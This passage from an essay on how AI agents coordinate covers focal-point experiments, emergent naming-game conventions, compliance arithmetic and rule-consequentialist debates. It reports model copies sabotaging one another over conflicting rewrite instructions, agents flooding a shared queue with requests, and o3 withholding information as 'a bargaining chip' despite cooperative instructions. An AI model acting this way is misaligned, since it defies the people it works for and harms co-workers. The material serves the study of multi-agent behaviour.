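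Dividing the work in advance has drawbacks too. Anthropic compared agents that each searched an assigned part of some software for security flaws with a group of 45 agents that used a forum to decide where to look. With the Mythos Preview model, the separate agents found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens. About half of the group's finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Assigned areas kept the agents out of one another's way, but also kept them from following promising leads elsewhere.

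Written instructions can also conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each instruction was clear, but none specified which took priority. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging one another's work. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. All three copies would have known which version to keep if their instructions had given one language priority.

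A rule that suits a small group may fail in a large one. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that taking turns could work perfectly for a few agents but break down among many, as some learn to get in first by flooding the channel with messages. Something similar happened when Anthropic had agents share a job queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The operator could easily write a rule allowing one request a minute, but could also build that limit into the queue so that extra requests gain an agent nothing.

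## Do current language models settle on the same choice without communicating?

Agents that share no written rule can still make the same choice if the same options stand out to all of them. Several recent experiments measure how often this happens.

### Measuring agreement

The *coordination index* is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group have chosen the same option. If *n* players choose among several options, and *k* of them choose a particular one, that option contributes

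*k*(*k* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

to the index. Adding up the contributions of all the options gives the total.

Suppose ten agents each pick one of five file formats. Six pick JSON, three pick CSV and one picks XML. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90, or 0.4, so two of these agents chosen at random will match 40 per cent of the time. Multiplying by the number of options, five, gives a *normalised* index of 2. On this scale, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

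Aharon and colleagues used the normalised index to compare more than 20 language models with people. The human answers came from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010, which used 14 multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and another 14 in Nottingham. Players answered under one of three instructions. Under "pick", they chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to guess a randomly assigned partner's choice. Under "coordinate", both partners tried to choose the same option.

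The models answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. The main results come from seven publicly downloadable models in the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss series, all released in 2024 or 2025. When trying to coordinate, these models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Aharon and colleagues also tested three closed models, GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They chart the scores in an appendix but don't discuss them, so their conclusions rest on the older, open models.

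### Saturday night, Florida and money

The models did worse than people on one Nottingham question, which offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.

Another offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida by a large margin. The models tended to choose whichever option came first in the list, which doesn't help them match when the order changes. When prompted to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Their score was then 2.86, nearly identical to the human score of 2.88. But the index measures only whether models match one another, and a model that chooses Ontario won't match a person who chooses Florida.

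The models sometimes based their choices on features that few people would notice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly picked 2000 when guessing what a partner would choose. Many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

Aharon and colleagues tested how well people and models would match each other by comparing a sample of human answers with a sample that mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. Under "coordinate", the mixed sample scored 0.54 lower than the human sample in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. In the search for a missing person described earlier, the machines could therefore all choose the same place, but one where the human commander would not look.

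### What improved the scores

Raising the reasoning setting of GPT-oss models from low to medium or high brought no clear gain and sometimes made the results worse. The larger model often wrote an increasingly elaborate justification and then chose the first option anyway.

A prompt about culture did help. It told the model, for example, that it was in Nottingham and should choose what a person from there would like. With this prompt, the models matched or beat the human scores on both sets. On the question about times of the week, they nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 out of 5. The prompt also reduced the loss from mixing people with GPT-oss-120B to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

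The culture prompt didn't work on every question, and it could lead a model to base its choice on obscure facts. With this prompt and high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. A prompt that described four general ways for an option to stand out had little effect overall.

Models also agree more with others from the same family. Scores rose when Aharon and colleagues grouped the Llama models together and did the same with the Qwen models. In Nottingham, their table gives the Llama group 2.50 under "coordinate" and people 2.18, although they write that people still did better than these groups. People there seem to have outperformed mixed groups of models, but not every family.

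### Sharing out discs with a person

The same study includes a game in which two players, placed at different squares on a board scattered with discs, divide the discs between them. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. With five discs, there are 32 ways to agree completely, and each is an equilibrium, but the players prefer different ones.

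Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss models with choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment. Two students together earned about 51 points over all the games, while a language model and a student earned about 61. The student's payoff depended heavily on the model's size. With the basic prompt, it averaged 19 with the 20-billion-parameter model and 32 with the 120-billion-parameter one.

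A much simpler player, which assigned each disc to whoever sat closer, did better still. It and the students together earned 66 or 76 points, depending on which side it played. Like Boutilier's robots, it used a shared rule that assigns roles by a difference both players can see.

Aharon and colleagues also asked models to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found, given a map and a starting point. The best of four prompts about human movement and prominent places reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near an obvious feature, it reduced the error of about 2.6 kilometres by 170 metres. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement with the hiker's location marked on the map, so a rescuer couldn't know in advance which cases these were.

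### Five models and 75 prompts

An informal experiment in an online forum post, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, tested models from five companies together: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model received 75 short prompts, such as "an island" or "a surprising word", and had to give a single answer to each without a list of options. The experimenter told the models that other AI models had the same prompt and that each would earn one point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, ignoring differences in capital letters and punctuation when comparing answers.

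GPT-5 scored highest, with 138 points, an average of 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible 4. The other four models scored between 123 and 128. Together the five earned 644 points. Each matching pair earns two points, so there were 322 matches out of a possible 750, a coordination index of about 0.43. That is high for questions with almost unlimited possible answers, though the experimenter had expected more.

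All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four chose Springfield as a minor town in the USA. Other answers suggest that a model failed to account for its partners. Grok answered "Grok" when asked for "an AI model". When asked for "a random looking string", it gave one 36 characters long, which no other model was likely to produce.

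Some failures may have come from models misunderstanding the instructions. The prompt "A rich man" drew five different replies, including "A poor man" and "If I were a Rich Man", and one commenter thought the models hadn't understood the task. The experimenter disagreed because the models' written reasoning showed that they had, and thought they gave odd answers when they couldn't find an obvious one.

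### Reasoning about others, or shared habits?

Another commenter argued that the models were not thinking about one another and matched only because they shared biases from learning on similar text. The experimenter replied with an extract from Claude's reasoning, in which Claude looked for a "schelling point answer" that other models would also choose, although the instructions had not mentioned Schelling.

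The extract is good evidence that Claude recognised the game, but not that recognising it changed the answer. If Claude would have named the same island with no partner and no points, the match came from habit. The experimenter accepted that a baseline was missing and suggested giving the models the same prompts without mentioning scoring or other players.

Aharon and colleagues' study already contains a comparison of this kind, because "pick" gives a player no reason to think about anyone else. These are the normalised scores without any special prompt:

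| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People scored little better than chance when they were just picking, and much better when they tried to match. The models agreed nearly as often when just picking as when trying to match. Trying to match raised the models' scores by 0.15 to 0.29, and people's by 0.73 and 0.98. On one question, about whether to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, the models' score fell slightly when they tried to match, from 2.80 to 2.71, while people's rose from 1.46 to 4.33 because they settled on money.

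The results with the culture prompt support the same conclusion. In Nottingham, the prompt raised both families' scores more under "pick" than under "coordinate". It seems to have helped more by giving the models a shared clue than by improving their reasoning about a partner.

The method partly explains the high "pick" scores. Each model answered every question many times but saw only three orderings of the options. If those orderings began with three different options, a model that always chose the first one listed would score about 1.6 on a five-option question, even with no preference among the answers themselves. People scored well below that.

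*The One-Word Census* (2026) shows that language models can converge on the same answer without trying to coordinate. It asked 105 models from more than 20 developers for one answer from a large set of equally good ones, with no game or partner. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees they named, so two of those answers drawn at random would match at least 90 per cent of the time. The exceptions were also alike, with mustard making up 91 per cent of the condiments named other than ketchup. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data, and related models shared rare answers too.

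Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have moved closer to the common answers, while the fifth generation of Claude moved away from them. An agent might therefore match the choices of unfamiliar agents more often after an upgrade without getting better at reasoning about them.

The difference matters to operators because a habit can fail when circumstances change. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) asked models to pick any word. In English, 41 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". In other languages, the models settled on different words, such as "peace" in Hebrew and "cat" in Japanese. Two agents prompted in different languages could each follow a strong habit and still choose different words. An agent that thought about its partner might notice the problem and choose something likely to stand out in both languages.

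*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) has copies of one model play a single round with no history and compares their score with what independent random choice would produce. A higher score shows that something links the copies' choices, but it could be either a shared habit or a shared line of reasoning.

The baseline without scoring is a better test, but it can miss cases where models do think about each other. If the models already agree on "oak" 95 per cent of the time, thinking about others can hardly improve the result. A model might also reason, correctly, that its first thought is probably everyone else's, and so give the same answer in both versions.

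A stronger design would use questions on which a model's habitual answer is unlikely to match its partner's. The experimenter could first record each model's favourite answers, then tell it about a partner with different favourites. For example, a model that likes "oak" might be told that its partner has just read a long text about willows and knows that the model has been told this. The experimenter could also change only the description of the partner, such as from another language model to a person from Nottingham, without advising the model how to choose. If the model's answers changed so that it matched each partner more often, habit alone would not explain the change. The culture prompt doesn't quite provide this test, because it tells the model what to base its choice on.

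Giving models options without familiar names also keeps them from relying on habit. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested language models on minimal games from zero-shot coordination research, which includes the ten-lever game, and found that even frontier models failed to coordinate. One possible reason is that knowing which tree or island people usually name doesn't help a model choose among identical levers.

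### Conventions that form through repeated play

Agents that fail to match at first may still learn to do so. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a *naming game* in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each round, two agents picked at random from a group each choose a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

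Each prompt lists the agent's last five rounds, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points. An agent therefore can't see its partner's choice during a round, but learns it afterward. The experiment tests whether a group can form a convention from experience, which is easier than matching a stranger's choice the first time.

In every group of 24 agents choosing from ten letters, all the agents settled on the same letter. This took at most 15 rounds of play across the group with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with Llama 2. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also settled on one letter at a similar speed. The agents weren't told to reach a group-wide convention and didn't know they belonged to a group.

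Flint Ashery and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 agents behaved early in the game, when the list had only two letters, Q and M. Agents kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a miss. In Boutilier's example, when both agents switched after a miss, they missed again. Random pairing avoids this problem because each agent takes its new letter to a different partner.

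### Unbiased agents, biased groups

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents ended up using the letter M, even though the letters were equally good and a single agent showed no clear preference between them. In 10,000 trials with no history, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin.

The bias came from how the agents responded to their histories. When a Llama 3.1 agent had failed to match its partner twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q also 85 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.1 did so only 45 per cent of the time. Asymmetries like this one pushed the whole group towards M.

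The effect differed between models. Llama 3 groups chose M in all 40 runs and Llama 2 groups in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups chose it in 26. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence of bias in Claude is weak.

### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups with a settled convention and added *committed* agents, which always used the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that made everyone else switch.

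| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that began with everyone using Q abandoned it without any committed agents. At the other extreme, Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two thirds of the agents were committed to Q. In a similar 2018 experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

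The figures are rough because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, and from one pair of letters. Llama 3 agents also remembered only three rounds, which may have made them easier to convert. Still, the wide range means that an operator can't assume a convention is safe just because every agent currently follows it.

### Did the agents invent the convention or recognise the game?

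Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arise spontaneously, because the models' training data probably includes discussions of coordination games, which the models may be reproducing. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked whether they recognised the game. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave the correct strategy of repeating a choice after a match. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one option.

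In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models answered as if they were playing a single opponent. In a group, different pairs match on different letters at first. If every agent kept its first successful letter, as the models recommended, the group would never agree. They add that a memorised script could not explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q or why committed agents can overturn a convention.

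The reply is convincing about which convention a group reaches, because nothing in the literature on coordination games favours M over Q, but it is less convincing about the reversals. An agent that repeats its letter after a match and copies its partner after a mismatch will eventually follow a persistent minority, and it could have learned that strategy from its training data. The agents did end up matching, which matters more to an operator than where the strategy came from.

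### The size of the group

Flint, Aiello and colleagues published a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, so the naming-game results all come from models released in early 2025 or before.

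Larger groups were more predictable. With one pair of words, GPT-4o groups reached the favoured word in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Given "her" and "his", groups of Phi-4 or QwQ-32B agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

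A single Llama 3.1 agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". An operator who tested a few of these agents together would therefore have predicted the wrong convention for a larger group.

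## When is it doubtful that the others follow the same rule?

Even if a group has a settled convention, or an operator has written a rule into every prompt, an agent that can't see the others still has to judge how many will comply. How much it matters if a few don't depends on the task.

Suppose 1,000 agents share a job that succeeds only if all of them follow a rule, and each follows it 99.9 per cent of the time. If their lapses are independent, the probability that the other 999 all comply is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.37. So even if one agent never lapses, the job will fail nearly two times in three. For an even chance that the other 999 all comply, each would have to follow the rule 99.93 per cent of the time, and for a 95 per cent chance, 99.995 per cent of the time.

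If the agents are perfectly correlated, they all comply or all lapse, and the probability that the other 999 comply is 0.999. On average, 999 of the 1,000 comply whether their lapses are correlated or independent, so an operator can't tell from the average compliance rate how often an all-or-nothing job will succeed.

If the rule's benefit is proportional to compliance, correlation between lapses doesn't change the average result. When each agent that complies adds 1 unit, the average is 999 units either way. An agent doesn't even need to estimate what the others will do, because its own compliance adds 1 unit in any case.

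Many jobs fall between these extremes and can survive a few lapses. With the same 1,000 agents, the chance of success is:

| Lapses the job can survive | Independent agents | Perfectly correlated agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.94% | 99.9% |

If the job can still succeed after five lapses, independent agents are slightly safer than copies, because when copies lapse, a thousand lapse together.

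### Different rules, beliefs and readings

Agents from another developer may follow a different rule. Suppose agents from two companies must divide 12 hours on a shared machine, and one agent's job is twice the size of the other's. Both companies want a fair division, but one company's agent splits the hours equally and the other's splits them by job size. If the agent that splits by size has the larger job, it claims 8 hours while the other claims 6, and their claims overlap. If it has the smaller job, it claims 4 hours and 2 go unused. Either rule would have worked if both agents had followed it.

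Agents can also follow the same rule and act differently because they start from different beliefs. In the first case of Whiff and Poof, suppose each will push if it thinks the other is more than 37.5 per cent likely to push. Whiff's developer built it to assume that a stranger will push half the time, while Poof's developer chose 30 per cent. Neither assumption is unreasonable when there is no evidence about strangers. Whiff pushes, Poof holds back, and they get 0.

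Such differences are more dangerous between agents whose aims conflict. Suppose agent A threatens to do B 10 units of harm unless B gives up something worth 4. B should give in only if it thinks A is more than 40 per cent likely to carry out the threat. A has bound itself to carry out any threat it makes. It makes this one because it believes B puts the chance at 60 per cent. B actually puts it at 20 per cent and refuses, so A carries out the threat, which leaves both worse off. A would not have made the threat if it had known B's estimate.

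Developers could agree in advance on how their agents should turn shared evidence into probabilities. Averaging the agents' reported estimates wouldn't be enough, because B gains by pretending not to believe A.

Two agents may also read the same words differently, as with the two ways of saving JSON. Copies of one model will probably read a rule the same way, so an operator who tests the rule only on copies may never notice the ambiguity.

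An agent told to follow whichever rule would be best for everyone may find that several are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes breaking the tie by choosing the rule closest to existing practice, which leaves less room for unexpected bad results. But this helps agents choose the same rule only if they share a practice. If a British agent and an American agent each follow local custom for dates, 03/04 means 3 April to the first and 4 March to the second.

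Changing conditions can make a good rule obsolete. Suppose 1,000 agents have instructions to take their figures from server A, and server A stops updating. An agent that notices this doesn't know how many others have noticed, or whether they will switch to server B or server C. If consistent figures matter more than recent ones, the agent may do best to keep using server A.

### Agents that don't do as they are told

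Even a clear, current rule doesn't help if agents ignore it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight language models in simulated teams, each made up of ten copies of one model working for 20 rounds. The agents began with different shares of 100 pieces of information, and each always had two tasks that needed four pieces apiece. They could look up who held a piece, ask for it, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks. Agents lost nothing by helping, because they kept any piece they sent and there was no limit on messages.

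The prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. An agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted, so it neither gained nor lost by helping. Unlike Whiff and Poof, these agents could communicate, so they could not have failed merely because they didn't know what the others needed.

A simple program requested every missing piece, sent every piece requested and submitted tasks immediately. It completed 204 tasks on average, and the table compares the models with it. In one variation, the system made all the requests automatically, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In another, it answered all requests automatically, so the agents only had to ask and submit.

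| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini failed mainly because they withheld information, since they did very well when the system answered for them. The written reasoning supports this for o3, which wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 per cent of its recorded thoughts, and in one called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way.

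The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in the normal game, but its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the system automatically requested everything that was needed. A model that kept answering at the same rate should have done better. The automatic requests may have changed how o3-mini behaved. If so, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate unwillingness from lack of skill.

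GPT-5 mini's output doubled when the prompt explicitly told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. The same instructions raised o3's output by 83 per cent, but only to about 31 per cent of what the simple program achieved. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's original output, to about 49 per cent of the program's.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its results. They tested only eight models, all from 2025, so a relationship can't be ruled out. The results do show that an agent can't infer what another agent will do from that agent's instructions alone.

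Some models keep cooperating when it achieves nothing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) paired models with scripted partners that made every contribution a loss. Every model still contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. In a group of copies, an agent that considers the stakes may behave exactly like one that always contributes, so good results among copies don't show how an agent would respond to partners that break the rule.

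Models also seem to differ from one another more than any one model varies. Studies of people playing the prisoner's dilemma have found cooperation rates of 20 to 50 per cent. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), each of twelve models either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated.

An average compliance rate of 90 per cent could therefore mean that one agent in ten runs on a model that never complies, and the rest run on models that always do. Among 1,000 such agents, 900 would comply, so a job that needed 850 would always succeed and a job that needed all of them would always fail. The main thing to find out about an unfamiliar agent may be which model it runs on.

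### Judging rules at less than full acceptance

Rule-consequentialists face a similar uncertainty when they choose which rules are best, because a rule's results depend on how many people accept it. If everyone fully accepted rules against theft and violence, nobody would need rules about punishment, and the best code would leave those rules out because teaching any rule takes effort. Real societies do need rules for dealing with people who reject the code, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to assume less than full acceptance.

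Hooker's figure is 90 per cent, which is close enough to 100 to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everyone, but low enough that rules about punishment are still needed. He accepts that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, since there is no good reason to prefer 90 per cent to 89 or 91.

Michael Ridge proposed in 2006 to avoid choosing a single figure. As Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, explains, Ridge would test each code at every rate of acceptance above zero, treat all the rates as equally likely, and choose the code with the best average result. These three invented rules show how much the choice of test can matter:

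| Rule | Everyone accepts it | 90% accept it | Average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: worth 100 if everyone accepts it, otherwise 0 | **100** | 0 | about 0 |
| B: worth 80 if at least 90% accept it, otherwise 0 | 80 | **80** | 8 |
| C: worth 60 times the share who accept it | 60 | 54 | **30** |

Rule A is best under full acceptance, B under Hooker's test and C under Ridge's. Ridge's test treats every acceptance rate as equally likely, which is also a choice, and often a poor one. If an operator knows from testing that about 95 per cent of its agents follow whatever rule it gives them, B is worth 80 and C only 57.

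Holly Smith pointed out in 2010 that any estimate that less than 100 per cent of agents follow a rule also requires an assumption about what the rest do. If 90 per cent of agents save JSON and the rest save a slightly different form of it, the operator may need only a small correction, but a dozen unrelated formats among the rest would require much more elaborate rules for handling errors.

Some philosophers would instead judge a code by the expected results of *teaching* it to everyone, however many people end up accepting it. They don't have to assume that a particular percentage of people accept the code, and they can account for those who misunderstand it or never care about it. This approach suits developers because they can give a rule to their own agents and measure what happens, but they can't teach it to other companies' agents.

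### Following a rule that others ignore

A rule that passes one of these tests can still be unreasonably demanding for someone whose neighbours ignore it. Suppose the best code requires everyone to make a burdensome change to help the environment, and nobody else is making it. Hooker recounts David Lyons's 1965 objection that it would be unfair to require one person to take on that burden for nothing. Portmore later argued that the person wouldn't even have sufficient reason to take it on.

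Derek Parfit replied that the rules should be the best ones across different rates of acceptance, and that one of them would be not to make sacrifices that do no good. This answers the objection about fairness by protecting a lone follower. But if Whiff and Poof both follow the rule "push, unless it would do no good", they can both hold back, because neither would do any good by pushing alone. With that exception, the rule no longer guarantees the best joint result.

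In 2018 Abelard Podgorski objected more generally to deciding what someone ought to do by looking at worlds that differ from ours in ways the person can't control. Worlds where everyone follows the rules are only one example, and allowing for imperfect acceptance doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an eccentric donor would pay a vast sum to charity if at least 90 per cent of agents named their files in capital letters, but almost none do. A rule requiring capitals would pass Hooker's test and, if the sum were large enough, Ridge's too, even though any agent that followed the rule would achieve nothing.

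A defender of rule-consequentialism could say that an act matters partly because of the larger patterns it belongs to, and Woodard thinks this is the best way to make sense of the theory. If you keep a promise because it would be good for everyone to keep theirs, you have what he calls a pattern-based reason, whereas a reason based on what this particular act will cause is act-based. He argues that any believable theory must recognise act-based reasons, and that rule-consequentialists already do when they allow people to break rules to prevent disasters. Disasters often threaten because other people have broken the rules, so the right choice then depends on what one act can do in the actual situation.

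Woodard's own argument against rule-consequentialism is about how it weighs the two kinds of reason. A disaster exception depends only on how much harm would result from keeping the rule. Suppose you will suffer a serious pain unless I lie, and the exception requires me to lie. In a second case, I will suffer an even worse pain unless I lie. If only the amount of harm mattered, I would have to lie in the second case too. But it seems I may tell the truth and accept the pain. So it also matters who suffers the harm, and perhaps whether they consent to it or deserve it.

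He also objects that the harm caused by keeping a rule is an act-based reason. Under the exception, act-based reasons therefore determine when pattern-based ones should give way, which is strange in a theory that normally puts pattern-based reasons first.

A rule-consequentialist could write a more detailed exception. Hooker's version already limits how much people must sacrifice to prevent disasters, and a code could also allow people to accept harm to themselves. Woodard expects that a theory with enough of these details would differ so much from current versions that calling it "rule-consequentialism" might be misleading. He also directs the argument only at theories that judge rules by what happens when people *comply* with them. It doesn't apply to Hooker's theory, because Hooker judges rules by what happens when people *accept* them.

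The rules that operators give to agents are more open to this doubt, because operators usually care about compliance. An agent told to "follow the rule unless that would lose more than 100 units" will consider only the size of the loss, even if other agents are relying on it to comply.

### Counting only those who will take part

In 1936, Roy Harrod suggested that people should consider who will actually follow a practice. In a passage Regan quotes, he discusses practices such as keeping promises, which are valuable as a whole even though each act may do less good than some alternative. If most people don't follow the practice, Harrod would ask whether the gain from all conscientious people following it would outweigh the losses from their individual acts. He called this a second refinement of utilitarianism. Expecting the objection that nobody is perfectly moral, he explained that he meant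 people "sufficiently moral to act disinterestedly in this kind of case".

Suppose a job worth 2,000 units needs at least 700 of 1,000 agents and costs each participant 1 unit. With a fixed acceptance rate of 90 per cent, the group would gain 1,100 units, so the best rule is to take part. But if only 600 agents are willing and they follow that rule, the job fails and they lose 600 units. Under Harrod's refinement, those 600 would stay out. If 800 were willing, they would take part and gain 1,200 units.

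Harrod's approach gives better results than an assumed percentage, provided the agents know who is willing. If 800 are willing but each believes that only 600 are, none of them takes part and they miss the gain. Regan's co-operative utilitarianism, which develops Harrod's idea, also requires the agents to have correct beliefs about one another.

### Fallback clauses and published rules

A designer can add a fallback clause for cases where the main rule fails. Suppose the program that merges two agents' files can always read CSV and can usually read JSON, which the operator prefers because it preserves more detail. The rule could be "save JSON, but save CSV if the program can't read JSON." Each agent checks the program for itself, notices a real fault 95 per cent of the time, and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time.

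If the program can't read JSON on 10 per cent of jobs, the clause reduces the rate of failed merges from 10 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. But if the fault affects only 1 per cent of jobs, the clause raises the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, because false alarms cause more mismatches than the clause prevents. A fallback works best when all the agents will notice its trigger or all will miss it, as with a warning that the program sends to every agent.

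Publishing a rule lets agents from different developers know what the others' instructions are. Many philosophers think that a moral code must be suitable for everyone to know, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea is closely linked to teaching everyone the code. Publication can also settle which of several equally good rules to use. It can't guarantee that agents will interpret the rule the same way or obey it. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, all the agents had the same instructions, but some still withheld information.

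### Reading one another's code

Agents could be surer of one another if each could inspect the other's program. The contents of one agent's program could then affect what the other does, even though neither sees the other's final choice. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) discuss three kinds of program for this situation, using the prisoner's dilemma as their main example.

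The simplest of these programs, called CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. Two exact copies cooperate, and neither player could do better by using a different program. But two versions that differ only slightly defect against each other, although they follow the same rule.

A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other even if their code differs. But proving anything about what a large neural network will do may be impossible in practice.

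The third kind runs the other program to see what it does. If two programs each began by simulating the other, they would never finish, so each must sometimes act without simulating. In a version for Whiff and Poof, each program pushes straight away 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. The simulated partner may also simulate Whiff, but after 19 simulations on average, one of the simulated programs pushes without simulating, and each program before it copies the push. Two such programs always push and get 10. If Poof's program always holds back, Whiff holds back 95 per cent of the time and they average 5.7, close to the 6 they could have had.

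The programs still need a shared default. If A's program defaults to JSON and B's to CSV, each chain of simulations can end on either format, so the files match only about half the time.

Simulation is harder in larger groups. If each of three programs simulates the other two 95 per cent of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels deep the simulations go. The programs are then certain to stop, but their average running time can still be infinite if they rarely act without simulating. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that programs of the first kind can.

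Developers may also refuse to reveal their code, and an agent that reads its partner's code needs some assurance that the partner is running it.

### Rules that cost little to follow

When agents can watch one another before the choice that matters, even a pointless rule, such as what colour to wear to a funeral, can be informative. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier simulation of groups with "silly rules" that placed little burden on members. These groups kept more of their members when something made members less confident that the group could enforce its important rules. The silly rules gave members more chances to see whether the group was still enforcing its norms.

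Suppose a newcomer thinks a group is as likely to enforce its norms as not. Members obey a silly rule, such as starting each message with a certain word, 95 per cent of the time if the group enforces its norms and 60 per cent if it doesn't. After seeing one member obey, the newcomer should put the chance of enforcement at 61 per cent. After ten independent observations of members obeying, the newcomer should put it at 99 per cent. Collecting that much evidence from an important rule that applies only once a month would take most of a year.

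Köster and colleagues tested whether silly rules also help agents learn to enforce norms. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 types was poisonous and, after a delay, reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point. In some versions of the game, eating the poisonous type marked an agent in a way that only the others could see. Any agent that punished a marked agent gained 15 points, and the marked agent lost 35. In another version, eating one harmless type also marked an agent.

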